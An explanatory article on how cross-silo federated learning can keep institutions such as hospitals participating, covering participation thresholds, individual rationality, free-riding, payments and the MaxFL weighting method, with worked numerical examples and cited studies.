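# Incentive mechanisms that persuade rational institutions to join and stay in cross-silo federated learning

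## What is cross-silo federated learning, and why might an institution refuse to take part?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not pool. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting model to a coordinating server, which combines these models into a shared version. Google researchers introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). They wanted to improve typing suggestions and photo selection on phones without collecting what people typed or photographed. In cross-silo federated learning, the parties are institutions such as hospitals, banks or drug companies. Each institution is called a silo, or in some papers a client or agent.

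A hospital with a few hundred cases of a disease may have too few to train a good model, and privacy law or commercial secrecy often keeps it from merging its records with those of other hospitals. Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without merging their records. But each hospital decides for itself whether to take part, and it can compare the shared model with one trained only on its own data. For some institutions the shared model is worse, and for others it isn't better by enough to make taking part worthwhile.

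### One round of training

The server starts each round by sending every silo the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each silo runs its own records through the model in small batches. For each batch, it computes the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the truth, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After one or more passes over its data, the silo sends the updated model back. The server averages the returned models parameter by parameter, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

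McMahan and colleagues named this procedure federated averaging, or FedAvg, and weighted each party by its share of the records:

new global model = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here w₁ to w_K are the models that the K silos return, n₁ to n_K are the numbers of records they hold, and n is the total. The fraction in front of each model is that silo's aggregation weight, and the weights add up to one. With these weights, training aims to minimize the average loss over all records. Every patient counts equally, so a large hospital has more influence than a small one.

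Three hospitals might train a model with one parameter, the predicted length of a stay in days. Hospital A has 600 records, B has 300 and C has 100, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each trains on its own records and sends the server its average stay, which is 6.0 days for A, 5.8 for B and 6.4 for C. The server computes 0.6 × 6.0 + 0.3 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 5.98 days, the same figure that pooling the records would give. One round is enough for a model this simple.

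Neural networks need many rounds, and averaging their parameters is riskier. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on 600 images each. Averaging a pair produced a bad model if the two networks had started from different random parameters, but a model with clearly lower loss than either network if they had started from the same ones. FedAvg relies on the second result, since every silo begins each round from the same global model.

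The method suits institutions that hold the same kind of record about different people. A bank and a shop that know different things about the same customers need a different procedure, in which they exchange intermediate results of the calculation.

### A few institutions instead of millions of phones

The original setting, with phones, is now called cross-device federated learning. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give its scale as up to ten billion devices, compared with 2 to 100 participants in the cross-silo setting. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the same cross-silo range. A phone probably helps train a given model only once. The server cannot address phones individually, and 5% or more of the phones in a round typically drop out because a battery runs low or a connection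 fails. A silo has an identity the server can address, is almost always available and can join every round.

If one phone among millions drops out, the server draws another and the loss goes unnoticed, whereas one hospital may hold more than half of a federation's data, and nobody can replace it. However, the server's operator can ask a hospital what it needs, record what it contributed and sign a contract with it.

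### When the shared model is worse than a silo's own

Pooling helps because a small sample gives a noisy estimate. Suppose the true long-run averages at the three hospitals are 6.0, 5.8 and 6.4 days, and individual stays scatter around them with a standard deviation of five days. An average over n records then has an expected squared error of 25/n. The shared estimate uses 1,000 records, so its noise adds only 25/1,000 = 0.025. However, its error for each hospital also includes the square of the gap between the shared average and that hospital's own true average.

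| Hospital | Records | True average stay (days) | Expected squared error alone | Expected squared error with the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 6.0 | 0.0417 | 0.0254 |
| B | 300 | 5.8 | 0.0833 | 0.0574 |
| C | 100 | 6.4 | 0.2500 | 0.2014 |

All three hospitals gain, and the largest gains least. Now suppose the true average at C is 7.0 days, perhaps because C treats older patients. The shared estimate moves to 6.04 and C's squared error rises to about 0.95, almost four times what it would be using only C's own hundred records. A hospital with n_k of the n pooled records gains from pooling only while the squared gap between its true average and the pooled true average stays below 25 × (1/n_k − 1/n). The gap must stay below about 0.47 days for C and 0.13 days for A, whose own estimate is already less noisy.

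Such differences between silos are called data heterogeneity. Silos may hold very different amounts of data, see an outcome at different rates, record the same condition differently, or have different outcomes for patients whose records look alike. Avent and colleagues point out that the last of these is the hardest for a single global model, because it cannot give two different predictions for the same input.

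Real hospital data show several of these at once. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* (Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues, 2026) used five intensive-care databases from four countries to predict whether a reduction in ventilator support would last. The share of successful cases ranged from 18% to 46%, and one database supplied 57% of all the episodes. Values for the blood protein albumin were 42% missing in one database and 99% missing in another. At every site, the local model beat the federated one by 0.01 to 0.05 on AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The federation combined decision trees by collecting them into one large set, so the result does not carry over directly to FedAvg. But the researchers also trained a model on all the data pooled in one place, which no federation is likely to beat by much.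 That model did not score higher than the local one at any site, so none of the five had a reason to join on accuracy grounds.

In other studies, federated training gives better results than training alone, mainly for institutions with little data. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* compares errors in measuring spinal angles on images. For one angle, a hospital with few images had a mean error of 16.5 degrees with its own model and 6.9 with FedAvg, while a hospital with many images had errors of 5.9 and 5.1. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, also found, in 122,251 intensive-care stays, that the advantage of training across sites shrank as a hospital's own data grew.

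How much an institution gains from federated learning depends on how its data differ from the other sites' data, as well as on its size. Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, trained models on 22,234 people at six clinics in Latin America and the Caribbean. The clinic in Haiti, which had 13,456 of them, gained almost nothing, while clinics with a few hundred patients gained a good deal. The researchers then split the Brazilian data into artificial sites and made them increasingly different from each other. FedAvg performed worse as the differences grew, and when the differences were very large, the sites did better training alone.

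Adapting the shared model to each site reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) includes a simulated federation of 25 blood-donation centres, each of which received a model fitted to its own donors. Twenty-four centres improved, but the one that had performed best on its own did slightly worse. This makes it harder to build a federation, because the strongest member is often the one the others most want.

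### What taking part costs

A better model is not enough reason to join, because the silo also bears costs. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, include computing, networking, compliance and infrastructure among them. Data preparation comes before any of these. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on such projects, and one gave the example of a field that one organisation labels "address" and another "location". In the ventilator study, the team had to convert 39 clinical variables from five databases into a common format before training.

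Compliance can be a heavy burden. Medical research rules in several countries allow only approved institutions to take part, limit each approval to one study and a fixed period, and require an audit log of who did what. The blood-donation test had to be a simulation partly because live training across the partner hospitals was still waiting for approvals.

The model an institution sends back may also reveal private information. The records stay at the institution, but a model carries traces of its training data. McMahan and colleagues noted that, in an extreme case, a single update to a simple model based on word counts can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Firms worry about exposing trade secrets as well as patient information.

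The last reason to refuse applies only to institutions that compete. Avent and colleagues describe an institution's fear that its data will improve the model of a rival that contributed less but receives the same result. In *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) expect this free-rider problem to affect organisations with good data most, since they give up the most for the others' benefit.

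### How one refusal leads to the next

Mechanism design, the part of economics that works out rules for people who pursue their own interests, describes this decision in terms of utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to a silo. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) defines a silo's utility as the performance of the shared model on the silo's own task, minus the silo's cost of contributing, plus any payment it receives (a negative payment means that the silo pays). The outside option is the best the silo can do without the federation, usually by training alone. Individual rationality is the condition that every silo is at least as well off inside the federation as with its outside option. An older version of the condition, which Alkarmi and colleagues tighten, required only that utility inside the federation not fall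 below zero. That version is too weak, because a hospital can benefit from a federation and still do better without it.

In the three-hospital example, with C's true average back at 6.4, joining lowers A's squared error by 0.0163. Suppose that the expense of lawyers and engineers is as bad for A as a 0.02 increase in squared error, while B and C have no such expense. Joining then fails individual rationality for A, so A stays out. B and C are left with 400 records and a shared average of 5.95 days. B's error is now 0.0850, compared with 0.0833 alone, and C's is 0.2650, compared with 0.2500 alone. Both were better off in the federation when A was in it, because A brought 60% of the data and its average lay between theirs. Without A, they have too few records and differ too much from each other to gain from sharing, so they leave too.

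*Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2022) describes the same spiral for larger federations. Participants opt out when the global model falls short of their requirements, the server trains on the little data that remains, and the next model is even worse. Yashwanth and colleagues warn that this can end the training.

The three hospitals have ended in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing its own choice alone. Social welfare, the sum of all the silos' utilities, would be higher if all three took part, because their combined error would fall by 0.0908 at a cost of 0.02 to A. The loss can be much larger than in this example. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, study parties that each want to reach an accuracy target at the lowest possible cost,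 and prove that even the best equilibrium can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation. Sometimes no equilibrium exists in which each party settles on one definite contribution.

In this example, C could persuade A to take part by paying it the equivalent of 0.004. A would then be slightly better off inside than outside, and C would keep most of its gain. This scheme has budget balance, which means the payments add up to zero and the server neither earns nor loses money. But it depends on A reporting its costs truthfully. If A can claim a cost of 0.03 and collect more, the scheme lacks incentive compatibility, the property that no silo gains by misreporting its data, its costs or the utility it demands.

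### What the server can change

The aggregation weights are the easiest thing to adjust, but in the example no choice of weights can bring the shared error below 0.025. A can therefore never gain more than 0.0167, which is less than its cost. In the variant where stays at C average 7.0 days, C, which holds a tenth of the data, would need a weight of about 0.65 for joining to be worthwhile. At that weight, A's error would be about twelve times what it is when A trains alone. Adjusting the weights can persuade a silo that is already close to satisfied, but it does much less for one whose data differ sharply from everyone else's.

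The server can also vary the quality of the model each silo receives. It may let a silo fine-tune its own copy, which often improved on the plain federated model in the HIV study. Or it may give weaker models to silos that contributed little, which Avent and colleagues think is especially useful among competitors.

Payments can persuade institutions to join when no model could. Alkarmi and colleagues measure how far a silo's utility from joining falls short of its outside option, and an upfront payment equal to that shortfall is the smallest that makes joining as good as staying out. Someone has to fund the payment, though, and Yashwanth and colleagues design their method for settings where payments are impractical or unwelcome.

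Working federations now use contracts. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed described projects run under legal agreements that set the training procedure, the data each member must contribute, who may use the model and what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

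## How is an institution's participation threshold defined?

A participation threshold is the lowest utility at which a silo agrees to take part. Researchers set it in at least four ways: at the loss of a model the silo trained alone beforehand, at the accuracy of the silo's current local model, at the best utility the silo could reach alone after costs, or at an accuracy target the silo chooses. The same hospital can be willing to join under one definition and unwilling under another. Suppose its own model is right for 80% of its patients and the federation's model for 82%, but the hospital considers the costs of joining as bad as losing three points of accuracy. It would join if the threshold were its local model's accuracy, but not if costs were counted as well.

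### A loss fixed before training starts

Cho and colleagues let each silo choose its own threshold, ρ_k for silo k. The global model w appeals to the silo if

f_k(w) < ρ_k

Here f_k(w) is the global model's average loss on the kind of data the silo sees, including cases it has not met yet. In the experiments, each silo trained a model alone for 100 small steps before the federation began, and that model's loss served as ρ_k from then on. Loss usually falls as accuracy rises, so the hospital joins. It could choose a stricter ρ_k to cover its costs, but the silos in the experiments had none.

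Global model appeal is the share of silos for which the condition holds. Cho and colleagues measured it in simulations with 100 clients training on pictures of clothing and 500 training on handwritten characters. Clients could leave or rejoin from round 10 of 200. The final appeal was 0.04 on the clothing and 0.02 on the characters with plain FedAvg. It was 0.37 and 0.25 with MaxFL, their own weighting method, which the next section discusses.

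Appeal counts the silos whose threshold the global model beats, whether by a tenth of a point or by ten points. The team considered adding up the margins, but wanted to measure how many clients the server could keep. They also report preferred-model accuracy, the average accuracy when each client uses whichever model meets its requirement, the global one or its own. In another test on clothing pictures, with clients that had taken no part in training, appeal was 0.08 for FedAvg and 0.55 for MaxFL, but preferred-model accuracy rose only from 98.5% to 98.8% because the clients' own models were already almost perfect. Nearly half of the clients switched to the global model for an average gain of 0.3 points, which even a small cost of joining would outweigh.

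A silo can only estimate its loss on cases it has not seen, using either held-out records or, as Cho and colleagues did, the training records themselves. A local model has already adapted to its training records, so its loss tends to be lower on them than on new patients, which makes the threshold too strict for the global model. The team found almost no difference between training and test loss, but they checked only the global model, not the local models that set the threshold. Varying the solo training from 50 to 150 steps left the appeal of FedAvg and MaxFL unchanged, but a hospital that really went alone would probably train for longer.

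### A check in every round

Yashwanth and colleagues replace the fixed number with a comparison that each silo repeats throughout training:

accuracy of the global model in round t > accuracy of the silo's own model from round t − 1

The silo tests the global model and its own model on the same held-out records. If the global model performs better, the silo trains it further and sends back an update. Otherwise, the silo continues with its own model and sends nothing in that round. For example, a hospital takes part if the global model scores 82 and its own model scores 80.

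This check applies to a single round, not to membership in the federation. A hospital that refuses in round 10 can accept in round 11, and in the meantime it still receives every global model and pays for its connection to the server. A participation rate of 50% could therefore mean that half the silos always contribute or that all silos contribute half the time. The rates also depend on how the researchers divided the data. Yashwanth and colleagues chose divisions in which a silo could train a reasonable model alone but still gain from the others, because with nearly identical data every silo would take part whatever the server did.

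A silo may add a safety margin m to the left-hand side, and a positive margin lets it accept a global model slightly worse than its own. The researchers allow only margins of zero or more, but an institution with costs needs a negative one. With m = −3, the hospital's left-hand side falls from 82 to 79, which is below 80, so it refuses. Yashwanth and colleagues deliberately leave such costs out of the utility.

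### Utility after costs

The individual rationality gap, as Alkarmi and colleagues define it, does include costs:

gap = u − v*

u = the silo's utility inside the federation, after costs and payments

v* = the highest value of (performance alone − cost of the data used) that the silo can reach by choosing how much of its own data to use

The standalone utility is v*. If the gap between a silo's utility inside the federation and v* is negative, the silo does better alone. The hospital's utility is 82 − 3 = 79 inside and 80 outside, so its gap is −1 and it refuses to join. Only costs that joining adds should count against the federation. If half of the three-point cost is for cleaning records that the hospital would need for its own model anyway, its standalone utility drops by 1.5 to 78.5. The gap is then 79 − 78.5 = 0.5, and the hospital joins.

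The standalone utility can be large. In one of Alkarmi and colleagues' settings, performance is 1 − 1/√(x + 1) when training uses x equally relevant records, and each record costs its owner 0.001. A hospital on its own does best with 62 records, which give a performance of 0.874 at a cost of 0.062, so v* is 0.812. If three such hospitals share their data and choose the amount that maximizes social welfare, each contributes only 43 records. Performance rises to 0.913 and each hospital's cost falls to 0.043, so each has a utility of 0.869, which is 0.057 more than it gets alone.

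*You Get What You Give* (Murhekar, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the older condition, utility of at least zero, for its payment mechanism. With the numbers above, a federation that left each hospital a utility of 0.10 would pass, although each hospital would lose 0.71 by joining. Zero is the utility of an institution that has no model and no costs, such as a newly opened clinic without records, and for such a clinic the two conditions coincide. An institution with usable data can train its own model, so its outside option is v*. Since it can also choose to use no data, v* is never below zero, and any silo that passes the test against v* also passes the test against zero.

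In this model, an institution pays the same price per record whether it joins the federation or works alone. The formula leaves out fixed costs that an institution pays only if it joins, such as a contract or a security review, which don't depend on how many records it brings. Such a cost is easy to add, and in the example any fixed cost above 0.057 would keep all three hospitals out.

Alkarmi and colleagues also trained real models for three participants with 400 images of handwritten digits each. When an image cost 0.001, all three stayed. When it cost 0.01, with the same images and task, some did better alone under one of the two payment rules compared. That rule pays each participant according to its Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the federation could be assembled.

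### An accuracy target with a confidence level

In the model of Procaccia and colleagues, silo i wants a model whose error on its own kind of data is at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

Pr[error_i ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

An institution's utility is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, minus a cost for each record it labels. The condition includes a probability because training data are a random sample, and an unlucky sample can give a bad model.

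In one of their examples, 90% of hospital A's patients have type 1 of a disease and 10% have type 2, while the proportions are reversed at hospital B. A model is assumed to be reliable for a type only after training on at least one example of it. Each hospital wants an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, so each needs a model trained on both types. Alone, A must label 29 records, because the chance that 28 records include no case of type 2 is still 5.2%. If the hospitals collaborate, two records from each are enough, because the chance of missing a type is then 1.6%.

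Whether the hospital with 80% accuracy alone and 82% in the federation benefits from joining depends on its target. If it wants 80%, its own model already qualifies and the two extra points have no value to it, so joining is worthwhile only if it saves enough on labelling to cover the other costs. If it wants 81%, it must compare the cost of joining with the cost of labelling more records itself. Even with an average of 82%, the federation may not reach 81% with the required confidence. If its accuracy varies from one training sample to another with a standard deviation of one point, it reaches 81% only about 84% of the time.

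An all-or-nothing payoff simplifies how hospitals value accuracy, since few would call a model worthless at 80.9% and perfect at 81%. Procaccia and colleagues argue that, under certain regularity conditions, a silo with smoothly diminishing returns would contribute the same amount as a silo whose target is the point where more accuracy is no longer worth the cost. They also show that most of their results still hold if silos have different targets or care about average error. Their assumption that every silo could reach its target alone, at a cost below what the target is worth to it, is more restrictive. A hospital with forty cases of a rare disease has too few to label to train a good model alone, yet such hospitals have some of the strongest reasons to join a federation.

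### Which patients, and how many

Whether a hospital's own model or the global model scores higher on held-out records can depend on which records are held out. Suppose the hospital's own model is right for 85% of adults and 65% of children, and the global model is right for 82% of both. If three quarters of the held-out patients are adults, the hospital's model scores 80% and the global model 82%, so the hospital joins. If more than 85% are adults, its own model scores higher. A hospital that is about to open a children's ward should therefore not test on last year's patients. Yashwanth and colleagues allowed for this in their experiments by giving each silo a different mix of categories in its validation data than in its training data, a difference they expect in practice.

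The number of held-out records matters too. In one of their tests, each silo had 800 held-out images. Under the per-round check, a silo refuses whenever the global model is not ahead, with no allowance for chance. Suppose the global model is right and the local one wrong for 6% of patients, and the reverse for 4%, so the true gain is two percentage points. With 800 records, the global model fails to come out ahead about 4% of the time. With 100 records, which is closer to what a small hospital can spare, it fails almost a third of the time. Repeating the check every round does not help much if the silo reuses the same records, because an unlucky set will keep misleading it.

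### What counts as the silo's own model

Under the per-round check, participating in the federation can itself raise the threshold. The hospital accepts a global model at 82% accuracy, trains it on its own records and ends the round with a copy at, say, 83.5%. The next global model has to beat 83.5%. If it reaches only 83%, the hospital refuses it, although 83% is three points more than the hospital could have reached alone. A threshold fixed at the hospital's solo loss avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for the better model the hospital now owns.

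Personalised models, which a silo adapts to its own data, can have the same effect. Yashwanth and colleagues applied the per-round check to three training methods that produce such models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, participation was 1%, 8% and 11%, compared with 53% for their own method, FedUCA. They explain that the shared model looks poor next to each silo's personalised one, so silos reject it and it receives too few updates to improve.

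Cho and colleagues found the opposite effect when clients fine-tuned the global model for five steps before comparing it with their solo model. For new clients on clothing pictures, fine-tuning raised FedAvg's appeal from 0.08 to 0.39. The federation offered the personalised model in this experiment, whereas in the other it had to beat that model.

Which of these is right depends on whether the hospital is deciding to join or to stay. A hospital deciding whether to join would otherwise have only a model trained on its own data, so anything the federation helps to build counts in favour of joining. A member deciding whether to stay can usually keep its copy of the improved model if it leaves, so that copy belongs to its outside option. A satisfied member may therefore leave, as a later section explains.

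### Costs, and getting the model without joining

A threshold that includes costs needs an exchange rate between accuracy and money, and Yashwanth and colleagues point out that neither their framework nor a payment scheme provides one. A hospital could work out its own. Suppose it would use the model on 1,000 patients a year, a wrong prediction costs 2,000 euros on average, and taking part costs 60,000 euros a year. Each percentage point of accuracy then prevents ten wrong predictions and saves 20,000 euros, so the hospital needs a gain of three points to break even and would refuse to join for two. With a two-point gain and the same costs, a hospital with more than 1,500 such patients a year would join. Large hospitals often gain less accuracy from a federation, but they can spread fixed costs over more patients.

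The threshold also depends on whether the institution has already joined. Suppose that two and a half of the three points pay for lawyers and data conversion, and half a point for running costs. Before joining, the hospital compares 79 with 80 and stays out. If it had already joined, leaving would save only the half point, so it would compare 81.5 with 80 and stay. This partly justifies leaving costs out of a check that silos make during training, but not when a server still has to recruit them. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025) treats the choice between global and local training first as a one-off game and then as a repeated one.

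Even small shifts in the threshold change participation considerably. In FedUCA, silos decide whether to take part using a prediction of their accuracy that lags one round behind and is slightly too optimistic. With this prediction, 53% of silos took part in an average round, and the global model reached 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When silos instead strictly checked the actual global model, participation fell to 40% and accuracy to 58%, but allowing a 3% tolerance restored both. Operating costs of similar size would have the opposite effect to the tolerance and presumably push participation below 40%.

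An institution may also be able to use the federation's model without contributing to it. *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models* (Kazlouski, Montoya Perez et al., 2025) compared this free-riding with joining and with training alone, using 11 hospital datasets to predict which men with suspected prostate cancer have a significant tumour. Across 10,000 random splits of the data, the mean AUROC was 0.842 for joining, 0.840 for training alone and 0.839 for free-riding. The largest hospitals, in Spain, Korea and Germany, did better with their own models, while the smallest gained almost nothing from joining compared with free-riding. *Hospital Participation in Federated Learning*, a related study of 19 hospitals, also found that local models often perform about as well as federated ones, which makes joining less useful for large hospitals.

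If a silo can free-ride, its outside option is the better of its own model and the model the others build without it. If that model were right for 81.5% of the hospital's patients, joining would add half a percentage point before costs, instead of two. Alkarmi and colleagues rule out free-riding by assuming that only participants receive the model, whereas Procaccia and colleagues assume that everyone benefits once it exists. A server that can withhold the model from outsiders can therefore lower the threshold without improving the model.

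## How can aggregation weights raise the number of satisfied institutions?

In FedAvg, a silo's aggregation weight depends only on how many records it holds. To keep more silos, the server can instead base the weights on how close each silo is to its participation threshold. Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea in *To Federate or Not To Federate*, calling their method IncFL. They later renamed it MaxFL, the name used in their work on global model appeal.

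### From a count to a weight

MaxFL starts from the share of silos whose threshold the global model fails to meet:

unsatisfied share = (1/M) × [step(F₁(w) − ρ₁) + … + step(F_M(w) − ρ_M)]

Here M is the number of silos, F_k(w) is the loss of the global model w on silo k's training records, and ρ_k is that silo's threshold. The step function is 1 if the number in brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Lowering this share raises the appeal of the global model.

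The difficulty is that training needs a slope to follow, and the step function is flat on both sides of the threshold. A small shift in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, whether a silo misses its threshold by 0.1 or by 10. Cho and colleagues therefore replace the step with the sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The server now minimizes the average of σ(F_k(w) − ρ_k) over all silos. By the chain rule, the slope of each term is the slope of the sigmoid times the slope of the silo's loss. The slope of the sigmoid is e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))², which is the same as σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)). The threshold is a constant, so it has no slope of its own. The result is

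slope of the objective = (1/M) × [q₁ × ∇F₁(w) + … + q_M × ∇F_M(w)], with q_k = σ_k × (1 − σ_k)

where σ_k stands for σ(F_k(w) − ρ_k), and ∇F_k(w), the gradient, lists how fast silo k's loss changes with each parameter. FedAvg follows a slope of the same form, with the silo's share of the records in place of q_k. The number of records does not appear in q_k at all, so under MaxFL a hospital with 600 patients and one with 100 have the same weight if they are equally far from their thresholds.

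A round of MaxFL differs little from a round of FedAvg. Each silo first runs the global model once over its training records to get the loss, and computes its weight q_k from that loss. It then trains as usual and sends back q_k and the change in the parameters. The server multiplies each change by its weight, adds up the results and divides the total by the sum of the weights plus a small constant. Without the division, training would almost stop whenever all the weights were tiny.

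### Which silos count most

The weight depends only on the gap, the global model's loss minus the silo's threshold. A negative gap means that the silo is satisfied.

| Gap | σ | MaxFL weight σ(1 − σ) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

A silo exactly at its threshold counts more than five times as much as one with a gap of 3, and almost 38 times as much as one with a gap of 5. This makes sense if the aim is to satisfy as many silos as possible, because a small change in the model can only win or lose silos near their thresholds. A silo far below its threshold will stay anyway, and one far above it would need a very different model, which might drive others away.

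Drift affects the two ends of the table differently, however. If the model drifts away from a very satisfied silo, the gap moves from −3 to −1 and the weight rises from 0.045 to 0.197, so the silo regains influence before it is lost. An unsatisfied silo instead loses weight as its gap grows from 1 to 3, so the model moves further away and the weight shrinks again. The method therefore does little to bring back a silo that has fallen well behind.

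Institutions with strong local models risk this from the beginning. An untrained model choosing among ten categories has a loss of about 2.3. A hospital whose own model has a loss of 0.1 starts with a gap of 2.2 and a weight of 0.09, while one whose model has a loss of 1.5 starts with a gap of 0.8 and a weight of 0.21. The hospital with the better model, which the others probably most want to keep, has less than half the other's influence in the first round.

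MaxFL's pseudocode does not match its derivation. The line that computes each silo's weight uses σ instead of σ(1 − σ), both in the 2022 version and in the one Cho and colleagues published in 2024. The σ column of the table shows the weights this line would produce. A silo with a gap of 5 would have about twice the weight of a silo at its threshold, so the silos that are hardest to satisfy would dominate. The text, the plot of the weights and the convergence proof all use σ(1 − σ). The experiments probably did too, because MaxFL held up well against clients that reported inflated losses, which would be hard to explain if a larger loss led to a larger weight.

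### Why the curve has to flatten

Most of the usual smooth replacements for a step, other than the sigmoid, would not help here. Cho and colleagues prove this for two clients with equal amounts of data that each estimate an average. Suppose two hospitals estimate the average length of stay, and the server minimizes the sum of a penalty on the gap between the shared estimate and each hospital's local average. If the penalty is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as the gap grows, the best shared estimate is always the midpoint between the two local averages, which is also the FedAvg result. As the estimate moves from the midpoint toward one hospital's average, the other hospital's penalty rises at least as fast as the first one's falls, so the total never drops.

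Because the sigmoid flattens out for large gaps, the shared estimate can favor one hospital. With loss in squared days, the midpoint is still the best estimate while the two local averages are less than two days apart. Just beyond that distance, the midpoint is no longer a minimum, and from about 2.8 days the shared estimate settles close to one hospital's average.

MaxFL's aggregation weights can help when, for example, three hospitals have 100 records each and average stays of 6.0, 6.4 and 11.0 days. FedAvg gives a shared estimate of 7.8 days, which is far from all three averages. The gaps, measured on each hospital's own records, are the squared distances from 7.8, which are 3.24, 1.96 and 10.24. The MaxFL weights are then 0.036, 0.108 and 0.00004. Rescaled to add up to one, they give a new shared estimate of 6.30 days, and one more round gives 6.20, halfway between the two similar hospitals.

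If the local averages are also the true ones and lengths of stay have a standard deviation of five days, as in the earlier example, each of the similar hospitals has an expected squared error of 0.165 with this shared model and 0.25 when it trains alone. With FedAvg, their errors would be 3.3 and 2.0. Two of the three hospitals therefore have a reason to remain in the federation, whereas FedAvg would satisfy none. The third has no reason to remain because its model is almost five days off.

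The starting model can affect which silos end up satisfied. For example, if two hospitals have averages of 4 and 8 days, MaxFL moves a first shared estimate of 5 days to 4, and one of 7 days to 8. Both results are equally good by MaxFL's objective. Cho and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where no small change improves the objective, but a better point may exist elsewhere. In a federation of a few institutions, a random starting model would be a poor way to decide which ones to satisfy.

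The theoretical guarantee for the number of satisfied clients is weak. In the two-client case, the expected appeal of MaxFL is at least e^(−1/γ²)/16, where γ is the standard error of each client's own average. For two hospitals with 25 records each, γ is one day and the guarantee is 0.023. With 100 records each, the guarantee drops to about 0.001. It matters because it does not depend on how much the hospitals differ, whereas the appeal of FedAvg falls exponentially as their true averages move apart. But the proven upper bound on FedAvg's appeal drops below 0.023 only when those averages are more than nine days apart. The team's simulations, with 10,000 runs at each distance, show the contrast more clearly than the bounds.

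The method also depends on the scale of the loss, which Cho and colleagues do not discuss. In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C had averages of 6.0, 5.8 and 6.4 days, and FedAvg produced 5.98. Measured in days, their gaps are all below 0.2 and their MaxFL weights are all about 0.25, so the next shared estimate is nearly a plain average of the three. Measured in hours, the same gaps are 576 times as large. A's weight is still about 0.25, but those of B and C are almost zero, so the shared estimate becomes A's own. Dividing every gap by a typical loss before applying the sigmoid would remove the effect of the units, but someone would have to choose the divisor, and that choice would determine how quickly a silo's weight falls as its gap grows.

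### What the experiments found

The main experiment, described in the previous section, used 100 clients for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 500 for EMNIST (handwritten characters). In each round, the server drew five Fashion-MNIST clients or ten EMNIST clients. Participation was compulsory for the first ten rounds. After that, the server could draw only clients that found the global model appealing at the time.

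Cho and colleagues compared MaxFL with seven other methods, including two that also give more influence to clients for which the model performs poorly. MW-Fed, which Avrim Blum and colleagues proposed in 2021, has those clients train for more steps. The fairness method q-FFL, which two of Cho's coauthors had helped develop, scales each client's influence by its loss raised to a power q. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 2 has four times the influence of one with a loss of 0.5. Two other methods in the comparison address data heterogeneity. FedProx keeps each client's model close to the global one, and PerFedAvg trains a global model that is easy to personalize.

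| Method | Clothing: accuracy (%) | Clothing: appeal | Characters: accuracy (%) | Characters: appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 43.7 | 0.04 | 35.2 | 0.02 |
| FedProx | 44.6 | 0.05 | 34.1 | 0.004 |
| PerFedAvg | 46.6 | 0.05 | 34.8 | 0.003 |
| MW-Fed | 44.4 | 0.04 | 30.4 | 0.01 |
| q-FFL | 29.9 | 0.00 | 16.0 | 0.00 |
| MaxFL | 70.9 | 0.37 | 57.3 | 0.25 |

Accuracy is the average over all clients when each uses the global model. MaxFL's accuracy was 27 points higher than FedAvg's on the clothing data and 22 points higher on the character data. By the end, 37 of the 100 clothing clients were still satisfied with MaxFL, but only about four were still satisfied with FedAvg, fewer than the five the server was meant to draw each round. Cho and colleagues attribute MaxFL's higher accuracy to this larger pool, which let the server keep training on more data.

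The failure of q-FFL shows that helping the worst-off clients is a different goal from satisfying many clients. It gives more weight to clients with higher loss, which moves the model towards those that are hardest to serve and away from those that were nearly satisfied. In a separate test on clothing pictures, its appeal was 0.03 with q = 1 and 0.00 with q = 10, compared with 0.55 for MaxFL. On Twitter messages, which each client had to classify as positive or negative, q-FFL reached 0.09 with either setting and MaxFL reached 0.41. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model trained to do reasonably well for every client may not outperform any client's own model.

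### What the gains are worth

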